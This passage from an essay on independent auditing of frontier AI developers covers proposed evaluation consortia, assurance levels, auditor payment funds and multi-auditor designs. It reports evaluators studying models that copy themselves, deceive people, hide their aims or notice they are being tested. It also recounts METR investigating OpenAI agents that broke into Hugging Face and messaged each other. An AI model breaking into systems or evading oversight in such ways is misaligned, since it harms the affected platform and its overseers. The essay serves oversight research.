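Both firms stand to gain if governments or customers insist on accredited auditors, and Desai discloses in the article that Schellman sells such services. Strict rules could also keep out small research groups that understand AI models well but have never audited a company. The argument is still sound, because a company that can choose among unregulated auditors has reason to prefer a lenient one. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

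The professions have begun to combine their methods. The AICPA (the US accountants' association) and AIUC (a company that certifies AI agents) now offer a joint service. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of agents, which the assessor repeats every quarter. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on annual ones, but if a developer replaces its model every six weeks, some versions will be released and replaced between tests.

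### The consortium proposed in 2023

Three years before the accord, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. Developers and third-party evaluators would join one international body that would coordinate tests of the most capable systems.

They thought the existing field had too few evaluators, races to the bottom, poorly allocated effort and barriers to sharing knowledge. Their list of publicly known third-party evaluators of large-scale AI risks, as of September 2023, had six entries, though they did not claim it was complete:

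| Organization | Main risks it studied | Known partners |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | Models that copy themselves or deceive people | Anthropic, OpenAI, UK Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Apollo Research | Models that hide their aims | Unknown |
| Palisade Research | Cyberattacks, self-copying | Unknown |
| RAND | Biological and cyber risks | UK Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Scale AI | Factual accuracy, reasoning, responsible behavior | Unknown |
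| Stanford Existential Risk Initiative | Deception, awareness of being tested | Unknown |

Only one of the six had publicly known partnerships with developers. The evaluators that worked with leading developers seemed to concentrate on extreme risks and neglect wider social harms, such as damage to financial systems or supply chains. Evaluators looking for their next contract tend to study what developers or donors ask about, but a consortium could have paid somebody to study the neglected risks.

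The proposed consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them to evaluators and accredit the organizations that ran them. It would also produce standards, help manage developers' safety policies and coordinate the response when evaluators found something dangerous. Delegation could make it harder for developers to shop for lenient auditors, as long as the consortium chose who ran each test.

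The proposal also addressed who should test what. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), mostly from Google DeepMind, had suggested that developers should be mainly responsible for testing their models' capabilities. Companies that build products on the models would study how people use them, and outsiders would study effects on society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted third parties involved in all three, and thought this split might look like an attempt to spare developers the consequences of misuse. The accord is closer to the DeepMind proposal, since each company monitors its own models' capabilities and the outsider checks whether that monitoring works.

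Part of the case for a consortium is that it simplifies coordination. If six developers, six evaluators and four regulators each had to deal with every organization outside their own group, they would need 84 relationships. With a central body, they would need 16. This would reduce negotiation over contracts and confidentiality, but the same number of models would need testing.

A central body that both accredits evaluators and assigns their work can punish a critic by giving it less work, without revoking its accreditation. It would also have more power over its members than the fact-checkers' network has. Letting developers join would create the same conflict of interest as in AILuminate. One of the proposal's authors also had an interest in the outcome, because they worked at Apollo Research, which is on the proposal's list and could have won work from the consortium.

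An international body would face resistance that a national one might avoid. Governments might not want foreign evaluators to examine models with military uses, and developers might fear that their secrets would reach a rival country. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommended starting with consultation, more research and workshops before seeking money to create the body. That was sensible for such a complicated institution, but the companies now have less than a month to choose auditors. Parts of the plan exist separately. Governments compare methods in one network, and developers meet in the Frontier Model Forum. The accord adds auditors but doesn't create a body to accredit them or assign their work.

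### Assurance levels, shared conditions and a common fund

Later designs are more modest, and each deals with one missing piece. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four levels of confidence that an audit can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit with restricted access, similar to much of the outside testing that companies already allow. Levels 2 and 3 add deeper access and depend less on the company's word. Level 4 uses continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty. AVERI recommended Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

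Adding the levels to the accord would be useful because a company could keep its promise with an audit at any level. If every report had to state its level, readers could at least tell a two-week review from a year of continuous checks. But a level describes how strong the audit is, not how safe the company is, and buyers who treat it as a grade for the company will misread it. A Level 3 audit that finds serious faults is more informative than a Level 1 audit that finds none.

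In the Frontier Model Forum's approach, outsiders join the developer's own process. This is practical because the developer knows its systems best and can direct a specialist to the right question. But it is a weak model for an audit, because an outsider invited to confirm one claim has no reason to look for problems the company left out.

The AI Evaluator Forum published the evaluators' own minimum operating conditions, which are the nearest thing to a shared standard in this field. A small evaluator can cite them when a large customer offers poor terms, but the customer doesn't have to accept them, and a developer can still hire a firm that has not adopted them.

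How auditors are paid may be the easiest part to change. All six companies could pay into a fund that selects the auditors and sets their fees, instead of each company paying its own auditor. If they contributed equally, each would supply about 17% of the budget, far less than the share of income that many fact-checkers received from Meta.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this kind of change can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also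 tied pay to accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions.

The researchers made all these changes together, so the fund's separate effect is unknown. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI company. Still, the experiment is better evidence than anything available on AI auditors, and it suggests that a fund should be combined with random assignment and repeat checks. People from outside the six companies should run the fund, since all six would benefit from lenient audits even if none of them could dominate the budget.

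### METR and the limits of access

The early work of METR, a nonprofit evaluator that began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, shows how much an outsider's conclusions depend on what a company lets it examine. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 (2023) that the team had tested early versions of the model but not the released one. The team also could not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. The released version could also handle longer texts, which might have made some of the tested tasks easier.

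METR was right to clarify that its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was not an audit. The work was useful research into whether a model could, for example, copy itself to another computer. But readers who heard that an independent group had "audited" GPT-4 might have assumed that the group had tested the final product or could have stopped its release.

By August 2025 METR's access had improved. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR background information about the model and let it read the model's reasoning, which can show whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account, but they couldn't tell whether the review had changed the report. An auditor should let a company check a draft for secrets and factual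 mistakes without giving it a veto over the conclusions. If the company insists on removing a passage, the auditor can mark the gap and state the passage's general subject.

METR went further in August 2026, when it investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* covers the agents' actions, their reasoning and their messages to each other. METR could hardly have studied the reasoning and messages without records from OpenAI. The work was much more like an accident investigation than a pre-release test, and it gave the public an account that did not come only from OpenAI.

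Records a company hands over may be incomplete, even if nobody intends to mislead. If an incident involved 1,000 agents and the company supplies the 300 records it considers relevant, an investigator can describe those 300 accurately and still get the proportions badly wrong. A better arrangement lets the investigator search the full set of records on the company's computers, draw a random sample, and report any request the company refused.

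METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing fees removes one obvious source of pressure, but a developer that dislikes a report can still decline to cooperate next time, and an evaluator needs that cooperation to test new models. A contract that guaranteed access for two or three years, whatever the findings, would protect METR's independence more than another rule about its staff's finances.

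### One auditor or several

Under the accord, each company needs only one auditor. A second or third would make errors easier to find, but only if the company can't choose which verdict to publish.

Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a company with inadequate controls and a 10% chance of wrongly failing one with adequate controls. If the auditors' errors are independent, the outcome depends heavily on the rule:

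| Rule | Inadequate controls pass | Adequate controls fail |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 20% | 10% |
| Three auditors, company publishes the most favorable verdict | 49% | 0.1% |
| Three auditors, majority decides | 10% | 3% |
| Three auditors, all must approve | 1% | 27% |

Hiring three auditors serves the public worse than hiring one if the company can keep two of the reports private and publish only the most favorable. A company can also get a favorable report by informally asking several firms what they would conclude and hiring the friendliest. The remedy is to register each engagement before work starts and publish every outcome, including those of engagements the company ends early.

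The majority rule does best in the table, which assumes that auditors make independent errors. Real auditors' errors will be correlated. For example, all three may rely on the same logs or interview the same well-prepared manager. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, three auditors provide only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Giving each auditor different sources of evidence would therefore help more than adding a fourth auditor.

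A fair objection to repeating every test is that it takes up the time of the company's engineers as well as the auditor's, and the people who understand a safeguard best are often the ones who should be repairing it. A second auditor can instead repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests. If the first auditor got 10 of 100 tests wrong, repeating 20 would catch at least one error about 90% of the time, with roughly a fifth of the original work. If only one test were wrong, the sample would miss it 80% of the time, so the second auditor should always repeat the few tests on which the verdict depends.

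The risk of leaks is a stronger reason to limit the number of organizations. If each organization with sensitive material had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak among three organizations would be nearly 6%. Much of this risk comes from copying material to the auditor's own systems, so auditors should examine models and logs on the company's premises wherever they can. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedding outside evaluators, which should make this easier. Some findings, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard, should go only to people who need them to fix or verify the problem.

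Companies may also worry that auditors will reach conflicting verdicts. Auditors who disagree have often examined different things, so they should first compare which model version they tested, when they tested it and what evidence they saw. If those differences don't explain the disagreement, a third auditor who has seen neither verdict can repeat the disputed test. Until then, the company should act on the stricter finding, and the published report should include both findings.

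If every company had a different auditor, it would also be impossible to tell whether a company did better because it was safer or because its auditor was more lenient. The government tests had the same problem when each language had its own raters. The six companies could solve it by arranging their auditors in a ring, with each auditor leading at one company and repeating a fifth of the tests at the next. Each auditor would then see two companies, and no two auditors would review each other's work. If an auditor's results were harsher than the other auditor's at each of its two companies, it would probably be the stricter judge. The six companies would pay for the equivalent of about 7.2 full audits instead of six.

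Each auditor in the ring would learn the secrets of two competitors, so some companies would probably object to particular pairings. The ring also needs six qualified firms without conflicts of interest, which may be hard to find by December 31. The companies could start with one auditor each, as they have promised, and keep the first contracts short so they can switch to the ring when those contracts expire.
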